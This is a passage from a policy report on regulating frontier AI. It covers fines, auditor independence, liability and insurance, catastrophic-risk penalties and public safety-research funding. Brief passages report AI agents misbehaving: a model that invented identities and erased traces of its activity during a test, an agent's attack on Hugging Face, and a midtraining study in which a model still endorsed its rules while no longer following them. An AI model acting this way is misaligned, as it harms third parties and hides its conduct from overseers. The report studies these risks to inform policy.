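| 139 | 2.5% | 19 | 39 | 389 |
| 230 | 1% | 81 | 162 | 330 |

Spending the first few million dollars above $69 million costs the developer almost nothing on balance, because it reduces the developer's expected losses by nearly as much. A fine of $2 million can therefore enforce minimum spending of $84 million, which saves society more than $50 million. Enforcing the full $230 million takes a fine of about $162 million. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide sales exceeds that amount for any company with sales above $5.4 billion, while fines under the US state laws are far below it.

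A government could also exclude the developer from its market, which might cost the company far more than a fine. But how well any penalty deters violations depends on how often inspectors catch them. The fine needed to deter violations is about $101 million if inspectors catch 80% of them and about $809 million if they catch 10%.

### Who hires the auditor and who sees the result

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices. According to the National Law Review, the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires these audits from 1 January 2028 for developers with revenue above $500 million. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including its own safety framework, and assesses its internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary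 and a redacted copy of the report.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a version of the full bill filed in May, the developer would hire and pay the auditor. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the payment couldn't depend on the findings. The auditor could see unredacted documents, but the developer could require it to read them on company premises and could restrict note-taking and copying.

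An Illinois audit could catch a company that promises a test and then skips it, which the public couldn't see under a law that requires only disclosure. But the Illinois law sets no minimum level of safety for models, and an auditor will have trouble finding a breach of a vague framework. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In the running example, a $1 million fine would enforce a minimum of only about $84 million, even if the state caught every violation.

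The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, also includes audits. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord includes a request that companies make sure their models don't hack or access other systems in unintended ways. It creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

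The companies have since agreed to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are to set minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim for a board committee to review compliance by the same day. The auditors could therefore start work before the companies settle what counts as adequate. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method, so the six audits may be hard to compare.

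| | Illinois law | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who hires the auditor | The developer | The company |
| What the auditor checks | Compliance with the law and the developer's own framework, and internal controls | Whether controls, monitoring and detection work as intended |
| Who sees the result | The public (summary and redacted report) and state officials | A committee of the company's board |
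| What happens if the company doesn't comply | A fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | No legal penalty |

In both cases the company chooses and pays its own auditor. An auditor who wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient, even if this year's fee doesn't depend on the findings.

In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, many factories have to pay private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, on how much it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. Half of the 473 factories continued to choose and pay their auditors. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year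 accurate auditors earned more.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates in their smoke, when the true share was 59%. Suspiciously many readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to pass a factory that exceeded the limit. The factories they audited also reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest ones cut it the most.

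The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't fully separate the effect of who pays from the effect of repeat measurements. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) also examined who pays, using nearly 17,000 inspections of factories that supply international brands. Inspectors reported fewer violations when the factory paid instead of the buyer, and when the same inspector had visited before. This study was not an experiment, so the factories that paid for their own inspections may have differed in other ways.

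Auditors of AI companies have more room for leniency than the auditors in Gujarat did. A second inspector can measure the same chimney and compare the result with the legal limit, but whether a developer's safeguards were "adequate" is a matter of judgement, and few people outside the companies have the skill to dispute it. Illinois forbids payment that depends on the audit's results. A state could go further by assigning auditors, paying them from a fund that all developers contribute to, and having a public laboratory repeat some of the tests. Repeating tests would require the access and expertise that AISI and NIST's centre have built up. Congress could instead choose a different arrangement. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would require independent audits under a uniform national standard, according to the National Law Review.

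### Outdated rules, small firms and industry influence

AI changes faster than committees can write standards. When the Commission requested its standards in May 2023, no AI agent could spend days breaking into another company's systems. A standard based on 2023 systems could make companies pay for tests that no longer matter. Process standards stay relevant longer because they can require companies to look for new dangers before each release without listing those dangers in advance. Officials can also keep the legal duty general and put the details in guidance that is quicker to revise. The Commission's interim guidelines would work this way, although following them would not give companies the presumption of conformity.

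Compliance also costs small companies a larger share of their revenue. A hypothetical $2 million audit would cost 0.4% of revenue for a company with $500 million, but 20% for a start-up with $10 million. Illinois avoids most of this problem by requiring audits only of large developers. A published standard can also help newcomers, who would otherwise have to invent their own safety procedures. But the EU's exemption for systems already on the market clearly favours established firms, because later competitors have to pay for work that those firms skipped. Fewer competitors might slow the kind of race that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues studied, but customers would have less choice and could face higher prices.

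Companies also strongly influence the standards they will have to meet. Signatories to the White House Accord will meet to set their own standards. In Europe, a critic of the process questioned the Commission about the transparency rules at CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts on JTC 21, according to documents from the European Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about EU institutions. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the drafting more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

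Committees can't easily do without the companies, because the companies have much of the knowledge about testing advanced models. The Commission can still refuse to list a standard it considers too weak, but that would mean further delay, and the rules for stand-alone systems take effect in December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready.

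## Liability rules and insurance

Liability law lets developers decide what precautions to take, whereas a committee writing a technical standard has to decide this for them in advance. People sue after they are harmed, so a company that expects to pay damages has a reason to prevent the harm by whatever method works best.

A company's expected damages are the chance of an accident multiplied by what the company would have to pay. If the developer in the running example had to pay for the whole $10 billion, its expected cost in millions of dollars would be x + 10,000 · p(x). This is also the expected cost to society as a whole, so a developer minimising its own cost would spend the best amount for society, $230 million, without any official telling it the figure. These numbers are illustrative.

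### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took too little care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, Judge Learned Hand gave a formula for how much care is enough. A company owes a precaution if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, times the size of the loss, L:

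B < P · L

Economists apply the formula to one precaution at a time, so P is the amount by which the precaution lowers the chance of an accident. Suppose cutting a test agent off from the internet costs $1 million and lowers the chance of a $10 billion accident from 5% to 4.9%. The precaution prevents $10 million of expected harm, so a developer that skips it is negligent. In the running example, the developer is negligent if it spends less than $230 million on safety work, the point at which the next dollar prevents exactly one dollar of harm.

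Under negligence, a developer that spends $230 million on care owes its victims nothing. If it spends less, it is liable for the full harm, and its expected cost for care and liability together is at least $330 million. These figures leave out repairs and lost customers. The developer therefore spends $230 million under both negligence and strict liability, which leaves a 1% risk of an accident. The developer bears the resulting expected loss of $100 million under strict liability, while the victims bear it under negligence.

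Liability rules affect whether a company releases a system at all. Under strict liability, a developer pays for harm even when it has taken reasonable care, so it will hold back a model whose profits don't cover that risk. Under negligence it can ignore the risk that remains after reasonable care. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, the law professor Gabriel Weil points out that American courts don't treat leaving a system unbuilt as a reasonable precaution.

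Under strict liability, a court has to establish how large the harm was and who caused it. Under negligence, it also has to establish what else the company could have done, what that would have cost and how much it would have helped. A court can't measure a developer's overall risk any better than a standards committee can, but it can consider whether a particular precaution would have prevented a particular accident, if the victim's lawyers can find such a precaution.

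Trout explains that, in practice, courts mostly compare a company's conduct with the best practice in its industry. If every developer spends $69 million, a court may well accept that amount as reasonable care, in which case a negligence rule would not lead developers to spend more.

### Harm that the company can't pay for

A company is judgment-proof if the harm it causes exceeds what it owns. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that a company has no financial reason to care about harm beyond the amount that would bankrupt it.

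| What the developer can pay ($ billion) | Safety spending ($ million) | Chance of accident | Expected harm without compensation ($ million) | Total cost to society ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 900 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 69 | 5% | 400 | 569 |
| 5 | 161 | 2% | 100 | 361 |
| 10 | 230 | 1% | 0 | 330 |

If the developer has $5 billion of assets, full liability leads it to spend about $161 million and accept a 2% risk. This spending is well below $230 million, but it achieves most of the possible benefit.

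A negligence rule can do better here. If the developer ignores the required standard, its cheapest option is to spend $161 million and expect $100 million in damages, for a total of $261 million. Meeting the standard costs $230 million, so the developer complies. Ignoring the standard becomes cheaper only when the developer has less than about $3.7 billion. This all depends on the court setting the standard at the right level, which is hard to do.

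The larger the disaster, the more AI companies are judgment-proof. Trout considered a sudden liability of $20 billion, about the most that insurers could cover for one company. In 2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all have paid it, while several start-ups would probably have gone bankrupt. Trout concluded that a lack of assets was not the industry's main problem. The leading start-ups have grown much richer since then, but limited assets still matter for smaller developers and for disasters that cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

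A rich company can also put its most dangerous work into a subsidiary with few assets to limit its liability. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) studied American industries in which workers faced hazards such as carcinogens. They estimated that attempts to escape liability increased the number of small corporations in the US economy by about 20% between 1967 and 1980.

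### Claims that fail or never start

Weak evidence reduces a developer's spending on safety, just as a lack of money does. If victims of the $10 billion accident can prove their case only half the time, the developer expects to pay $5 billion and again spends $161 million on safety. If they succeed one time in five, it spends $69 million, and at one in ten it spends nothing.

AI can make liability hard to prove because victims may not know it was involved. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who uses an AI tool to find a software flaw and write malicious code, while the victim sees only the damage. In AISI's July test, Mythos 5 invented identities and edited its own earlier activity, so a maintainer it had harmed might have spent months looking for a human attacker.

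When several companies contribute to a product, contracts can also move the loss away from the company best able to prevent it. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the customer's fees for the previous twelve months, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 report from the think tank CSIS. Suppose the firm behind the hospital assistant pays its model provider $100,000 a year under such terms, and an error in the model leads to a $5 million award for an injured child. The firm can recover at most $100,000 from the provider. Large customers often accept these terms because only a few companies sell frontier models. The main exception is copyright, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to cover their customers' losses.

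Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that makers of physical goods used similar disclaimers until courts invalidated them in the twentieth century. Software makers still use theirs. But a contract doesn't bind people who never agreed to it, so the maintainer or the injured child can still try to sue the provider directly.

Long delays before harm appears weaken liability further. Workers breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s and sued decades later, when some of the companies responsible no longer existed. A coding agent might leave a flaw in a bank's software that nobody exploits for ten years. If the agent's developer has a 50% chance of closing before then, its expected damages fall by half. Even if it survives, the managers responsible will probably have left.

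Some harms, such as human extinction, would leave nobody able to sue. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, adds that AI-generated misinformation in an election is unlikely to support a lawsuit, and that many governments are immune from claims over their own use of AI. A developer might move to a country with weaker rules. Its victims could still win in their own courts, but they would struggle to collect damages if the developer had no assets in their country.

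### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes that companies pay for the worst disasters in advance. When a system causes a small accident that is a sign of a much larger danger, the court would order the company to compensate the victims and to pay punitive damages for the larger risk it took.

Suppose a system has a 5% chance of causing a $100 million accident, and the same fault has a 0.1% chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe after which nobody could collect damages. The expected harm is $5 million from the accident and $100 million from the catastrophe, but under ordinary damages the company expects to pay only the $5 million. If a court would add $2 billion in punitive damages after the accident, the company expects to pay 5% of $2.1 billion, or $105 million, which equals the total expected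 harm.

The method works only if small accidents are likely to come first. If the chance of a small accident were 1%, the punitive award would have to be $10 billion, and a developer with $5 billion couldn't pay it. Weil accepts that liability does little about disasters that happen without warning. A company might also learn to prevent the small accidents, or hide them, without reducing the larger danger. Weil would therefore base the award on how much the precautions against small accidents also reduce the catastrophic risk. A jury would need expert evidence on that effect and on the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

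American law would need two major changes to allow this. Punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and no precedent bases them on harm that didn't occur. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make both changes. The US Supreme Court also said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the example is 20 times as large.

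The OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face would be a good test of the idea. According to CSIS, the agent touched no customer data, so ordinary damages might be small, whereas Weil's rule would base the payment on the harm such an agent might have done. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for community defences, and OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its report.

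### Minimum assets and compulsory insurance

A government can deal with judgment-proof companies more directly by requiring them to hold enough money to cover the harm they might cause. If the developer in the example had to hold $10 billion, strict liability would again lead it to spend $230 million. But the rule would shut out start-ups, and it would not affect companies that already have far more than the required amount.

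Governments can require companies to carry insurance, for which they pay a yearly premium. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studied what happened when Texas began to require oil and gas producers to insure against environmental damage. Some small producers, often those with poor environmental records, left the business, and pollution fell.

Whether insurance makes AI safer depends on how the insurer sets the premium. Suppose the developer has to insure the full $10 billion. If the insurer could observe all of the developer's safety work, it would charge 10,000 · p(x), and the developer would spend $230 million on safety to keep its total cost down. If the insurer charged a flat fee, the developer's only reason to spend on safety would be the fear of losing customers, a problem economists call moral hazard. For a developer with $5 billion, insurance improves on liability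 alone only if the premium reflects more than half of each reduction in risk.

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that AI insurers will get their customers to reduce risk, because cyber insurers didn't. Companies rarely had to report attacks, so insurers lacked data on them. Insurers relied on long questionnaires that missed how a customer had set up its defences, and a more thorough insurer risked losing the customer to a rival. Most premiums depended on revenue or industry, so better security saved a company little money. Insurers also supplied lawyers who sometimes kept the findings of investigations out of written records, which reduced the customer's liability but not the chance of another attack.

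Insurers have done better where they could inspect the danger. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) found that leaks from underground fuel tanks fell by more than 20% after Michigan closed a state fund that paid for clean-ups and tank owners had to turn to private insurers. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers US nuclear plants, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants regularly and adjusts each plant's premium based on what the inspectors find.

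Trout tries to explain the difference. Insurers reduce harm most when they cover a few large customers against very large losses, because waiting to learn from claims would cost them too much. It also helps if the insurer specialises in one industry or is a mutual, owned by its customers. Clear, strict liability helps too, since it leaves less room for legal dispute and makes preventing accidents the cheaper option. Trout uses these conditions to compare two possible laws.

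| | The law Trout expects to achieve little | The law Trout recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to insure | Many developers and downstream firms | A few frontier developers |
| Against what | Many kinds of harm, most of them small | Named catastrophes, with no exclusions for them |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Who may sell the cover | Any insurer, including the developer's own subsidiary | Financially strong outside insurers only |

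The recommended cover isn't for sale today. Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of it for a yearly premium of 6 to 10% of the sum insured, compared with 0.05 to 0.5% for typical cyber insurance. Above $500 million, the market would probably fail. Trout would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer and, if they didn't, threaten to make the insurance industry set up a joint pool at higher prices.

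A mutual could also pay for research that no single developer wants to fund. If it covered the full harm from accidents at both of the developers that can copy each other's safety work, it would gain from spending the whole $300 million that is best for society. American car insurers did something similar in 1959, when they founded an institute whose crash tests have influenced car design for decades.

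Under a negligence rule, however, a single insurer could have an incentive to avoid research that improves the industry's best practice, because it would raise the level of care that courts expect from all its customers. Insurers also misprice risks they haven't thought of, as they did with terrorism before the attacks of September 2001.

Insurance can't replace liability, because a company that doesn't have to compensate the people it harms has no liability to insure. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on California's draft AI policy report, argues that insurance alone will not make companies bear the costs they cause.

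Geistfeld describes an insurance cost of strict liability in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*. Many accident victims already have health insurance. If AI companies insure against the same injuries, customers pay for the second policy through higher prices. Strict liability could therefore leave people worse off even if it prevented some accidents.

### Limited liability with the state behind it

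In the 1950s, private insurers refused to cover commercial nuclear power at any price the utilities could pay. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which now requires two layers of coverage. Each plant buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all US reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The operators' liability stops there, and Congress decides what to do about the rest.

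Each operator pays for accidents at other companies' plants, so it has a reason to care how they are run. The limit on liability weakens this incentive. In the running example, a limit of $5 billion has the same effect on prevention as assets of $5 billion. In either case, the developer spends $161 million and accepts a 2% risk. State money would compensate the victims for the remaining $5 billion, but it wouldn't make the accident less likely.

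Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, has called for compulsory insurance for AI companies, similar to that for nuclear plants. CSIS considers this approach a poor fit for AI. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, all at known sites and under one regulator, and an accident would happen at one site. A fault in a widely used AI model could cause losses at thousands of unrelated businesses at once. CSIS prefers a federal backstop like the one for terrorism insurance, which would cover only losses above a large amount that the industry pays first. Officials would still need a way to certify that one model's fault had caused thousands of separate losses.

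### How much liability would stop a race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance scholar David Tan, calculates the size of the penalty needed to stop two rivals from rushing to release AGI when the winner takes everything.

Suppose that deploying AGI costs $90 billion and has a 90% chance of being safe, and that a catastrophe would cost each of the two sides $1 trillion. Each side would bear that loss whether or not it deployed, so it ignores the loss and deploys if 90% of the prize exceeds $90 billion, which requires a prize above $100 billion. A planner who counted both sides' losses would add $200 billion (10% of $2 trillion) to the cost and wait until the prize reached about $322 billion.

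A penalty that falls only on the side that deploys an unsafe system would have to equal both sides' combined losses, $2 trillion, to make that side wait for a prize of $322 billion. Tan acknowledges that no company or government could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe. A smaller penalty would still help a little. With a $500 billion penalty, for instance, each side would wait for a prize of about $156 billion.

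Nobody could collect the penalty after a catastrophe, so developers would have to deposit the money beforehand. They would lose it if they deployed a system without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. Tan's formula charges the penalty only when the system turns out to be unsafe, which happens 10% of the time, so a deposit lost on every uncertified deployment could be $200 billion instead of $2 trillion and have the same effect. That deposit would still be enormous, and it would work only if the certificate were a reliable sign of safety.

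A developer that expects to dominate the world may think winning is worth losing its deposit. Tan would therefore also guarantee the loser a share of the prize, about 34% with these numbers. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a voluntary alternative, in which the racers pay into a fund that speeds up safety research. Both schemes need either an authority over all the racers or the racers' consent, which is hard to obtain when the racers are rival states.

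### The law in late 2026

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to software, including AI systems. Member states have to put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. The parents of a child harmed by the hospital assistant would have to show that it was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anybody was careless. If the technology makes this too hard to prove, a court can order the company to hand over evidence, and can presume the defect or the causal link when it seems likely. A contract can't remove the company's liability to the injured person.

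The directive does much less about agents that attack strangers. Only individuals can claim, so Hugging Face, as a company, could not. They can claim only for death, injury (including recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost personal data. The original 1985 directive produced few successful claims, and the law professor Andrea Bertolini, quoted by CSIS, thinks the reform leaves its main weaknesses in place.

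The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 to give victims who still have to prove fault the same protection as people harmed by other technologies. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. The European Parliament declined to challenge the withdrawal, according to Tech Policy Press's *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Each country's own law therefore still governs claims based on fault.

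In the United States, the best-known injury cases concern chatbots and suicide. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued the maker of a chatbot to which her 14-year-old son had become intensely attached before he killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed and treated the app as a product for the design claims. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death. The parents of a 16-year-old who died after long conversations with ChatGPT have sued OpenAI. Anthropic agreed to a much larger payment, $1.5 billion, in a copyright case in which authors could show which books the company had copied.

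Two Senate bills from 2025 would change AI developers' liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective designs and missing warnings. The RISE Act would protect developers from lawsuits when a professional uses their system, if the developers publish certain information about it. Under the RISE Act, a doctor who accepted a dose suggested by a hospital's AI assistant could be liable while the developer was not.

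Meanwhile, insurers are moving to exclude AI-related damage from business policies. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators have approved more than 80% of requests. One proposed exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a lawsuit that merely mentions AI could leave a company without cover. Many policies still cover AI by default, and AIG says it has no plans to use its exclusion yet. In July 2026, the company that writes standard policy wording for US insurers confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents.

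Specialist insurers sell new AI policies, but most are small.

| Cover | Limit | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Armilla AI | $25 million | Poor performance, false outputs and breaches of regulations |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | $50 million | AI-related losses of businesses |
| OpenAI's own cover, as reported in 2025 | $300 million | Emerging AI risks |

Another insurer, Munich Re, agrees on an error rate with the customer and pays if the system does worse. The insurer has to measure reliability to sell such a policy, so the premium can reflect it. Nobody has an equivalent measure of controllability. Even OpenAI's reported cover would pay for only 3% of the $10 billion accident in the example.

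### Whether liability slows innovation

Evidence from other industries suggests that whether lawsuits stop developers from building useful products depends on how large the liability is and where in the supply chain it falls. Developers often warn that lawsuits would have this effect.

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared American manufacturers' liability costs with their research spending and new products. Low and moderate liability costs were associated with more innovation, presumably because companies redesigned their products to make them safer, while very high costs were associated with less. At the average level, liability was estimated to raise research spending relative to sales by about 15%. The study was observational, so the relationship may not be causal. The results also may not apply to AI companies, which have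 very few court decisions to help them predict their liability, whereas makers of physical goods in the 1980s had decades of them.

*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) studies a sudden rise in liability risk for suppliers of implant materials. In the 1980s Vitek, a small company, sold jaw implants that contained a few cents' worth of DuPont's Teflon. The implants failed, Vitek went bankrupt, and thousands of patients sued DuPont instead. DuPont won almost all the cases but spent heavily on its defence, and it and other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. The paper compares patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after the lawsuits. Implant patents fell by about a third relative to the others, while the suppliers' own patenting of new materials didn't change noticeably. Congress gave the suppliers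 legal protection in 1998.

Like DuPont, providers of general AI models sell to thousands of downstream firms and may earn little from any one use. If a few lawsuits over drug doses could cost a provider more than all its revenue from hospitals, it might ban medical uses, and the firm behind the hospital assistant would lose its supplier. But DuPont made an ordinary plastic and could do little to make a jaw implant safer. A model provider can often prevent the error, so exempting it from liability, unlike exempting DuPont, would remove a useful incentive.

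## Public research funding

Governments can fund safety research that companies have too little reason to do themselves, and the results can help every developer. This funding also supports other policy tools, because auditors and courts can apply a good test only after someone has developed it.

### Research that companies leave undone

The economist Kenneth Arrow explained in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) why markets produce too little knowledge. Research can cost millions, but sharing the results costs almost nothing, so knowledge does the most good when everyone can use it for free. But a company that gives its findings away earns nothing from them. Selling them is difficult because a buyer can't judge a finding's value before seeing it, and has no need to pay afterwards. Research may also fail, and a company that can't spread that risk will avoid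 the most uncertain projects.

Much safety research benefits people whom its producer can't charge. Every developer, customer and court could use a sound test of whether AI agents respect other people's systems, but its inventor could charge few of them. The same is true of basic methods, such as ways to read a model's internal computations. A developer that spends $10 million discovering that a training method doesn't work could save its rivals the same sum by publishing the result, but would gain nothing by doing so. A developer also can't produce independent checks itself, however much it spends, because their value depends on someone else carrying them out.

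Public research funding adds little when it pays for work on a company's own product. A firm that sells a drug-dose assistant to hospitals can win customers by fixing the assistant's errors in children's doses, so public money for that work would mostly replace the firm's own. Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, expects companies to neglect less visible work, such as costly research into models' unexpected abilities, defences against attacks by foreign states, and dangers that arise when many agents interact.

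### More work or better methods

In the running example, the government could subsidise the developer's safety work or pay for research that improves it. The numbers are again illustrative.

If the government pays half of all safety costs, the developer minimises 0.5x + 200 · e^(−x/100). Its cost is lowest when total safety spending is 100 · ln 4, or about $139 million, and the chance of an accident falls from 5% to 2.5%. Total spending doubles, but the developer still pays $69 million and taxpayers pay the rest.

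If public research makes each dollar of safety work twice as effective, the chance of an accident becomes 0.10 · e^(−x/50). The developer minimises x + 200 · e^(−x/50) and spends 50 · ln 4, or about $69 million, the same as before, and the risk again falls to 2.5%. If the research made each dollar four times as effective, the developer would cut its spending to $52 million and the risk would still fall, to 1.25%. An official who looked only at company budgets would therefore wrongly conclude that the research had failed.

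Public funding does not reduce risk if it pays for work that the developer would have done anyway. If a government laboratory does $50 million worth of the developer's routine testing, the developer cuts its own spending to $19 million and the risk stays at 5%. Economists call this crowding out. When public spending instead causes companies to spend more, they call it crowding in.

| What the government pays for | Taxpayers' cost ($ million) | Developer's spending ($ million) | Chance of accident |
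|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 69 | 5% |
| Testing that the developer would have done | 50 | 19 | 5% |
| Half of all safety costs | 69 | 69 | 2.5% |
| Research that makes safety work twice as effective | Cost of the research | 69 | 2.5% |
| Research that makes safety work four times as effective | Cost of the research | 52 | 1.25% |

With one developer, research that doubles effectiveness is better value than the subsidy if it costs less than $69 million. With ten such developers, the subsidy would cost about $690 million, but the government would still pay for the research only once. However, a subsidy reliably buys more work, while a research programme is not guaranteed to double effectiveness.

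### The UK's Alignment Project

In July 2025, AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research outside the AI companies. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how it chose the first grants. AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101. AISI helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and then expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. In February 2026, AISI announced grants for 60 projects.

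The fund holds £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and researchers can also receive computing credits and advice from AISI's scientists. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* states that the winners work in eight countries and that the funders include governments, charities and AI companies. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also contribute.

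The projects draw on many fields. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules, incentives and a system's memory affect its behaviour. Two Stanford researchers are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is designing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

One of the first results is largely negative. Alignment midtraining continues a model's basic training on large numbers of documents about how it should behave, in the hope that it will then behave well in situations nobody has demonstrated. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested the method in an invented world where a model chooses ships for trading runs:

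1. They trained a model on 190 million tokens (fragments of words) of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules.
2. They then gave it 8,192 example decisions in which following the charter and making the most profit led to the same choice.
3. Finally, they tested it on decisions where the two conflicted. It followed the charter 90% of the time.

When the researchers replaced just 2% of the examples in the second step with ones that favoured profit, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. It still described and endorsed the charter about as readily when asked, so an ordinary conversation would not have revealed the change. Midtraining also carried over poorly to rules not demonstrated in the later examples. In one model, it raised compliance with those rules from 19% to only 53%, even though all the later examples favoured the charter.

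AI companies may have better versions of the method than the public ones Baines and colleagues could copy. But a company has little reason to publish a finding like this, and every developer that relies on midtraining can treat it as a warning.

The project's future is uncertain. In February AISI promised a second round for the summer, but it now says on its website that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. It expects to offer other academic grants. Members of the team that ran the fund, including AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, have founded an independent nonprofit called Resolution.

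The UK's October 2026 budget gave AISI another £120 million, which Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* says is for testing and research. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article, puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million, so the increase equals nearly two years of funding. The October budget also included £40 million for a new unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). AISI also has smaller grant schemes. For example, its £5 million Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 per project for work that includes human oversight of autonomous systems, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*.

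### Programmes in other countries

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it did in each of the two previous years. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that a House bill would give CAISI $20 million a year, and that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks it needs closer to $100 million. In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Officials can still use the unpublished results, but customers and other researchers can't, so the public gets less from the same spending.

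The main US grant programme in this area is AI Forge, which the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation announced in June 2026. University-led teams will work on 15 problems in interpretability, control of AI systems, and resistance to deliberate attack. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) says that industry neglects many of these problems because they lack immediate commercial uses. Officials chose the problems with representatives of AI companies and the defence and intelligence agencies, and will revisit them every six months. DARPA's announcement gives no budget. Griffin's *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge* (2026) puts individual projects at $750,000 to $3 million, but Griffin writes for a company that sells help with grant applications.

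In July 2026 the U.S. government pledged a much larger sum, $5 billion, for using AI in science rather than for making AI more reliable or controllable (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Overall federal research funding is set to fall in 2027.

Other governments have smaller programmes, or programmes that are harder to separate from general AI research:

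- **Canada** set aside C$50 million over five years for its AI safety institute in 2024. The institute's research programme also pays for four projects in the Alignment Project at C$165,000 each for one year, as Brooks (2026) reports in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*.
- **The European Union** pays for research on trustworthy AI through Horizon Europe, its general research programme. In 2025 its AI Office also offered contracts worth about €9 million for technical help in assessing the risks of general-purpose models.
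- **Singapore** put S$50 million into a Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University in 2022, and made the centre its AI safety institute two years later.
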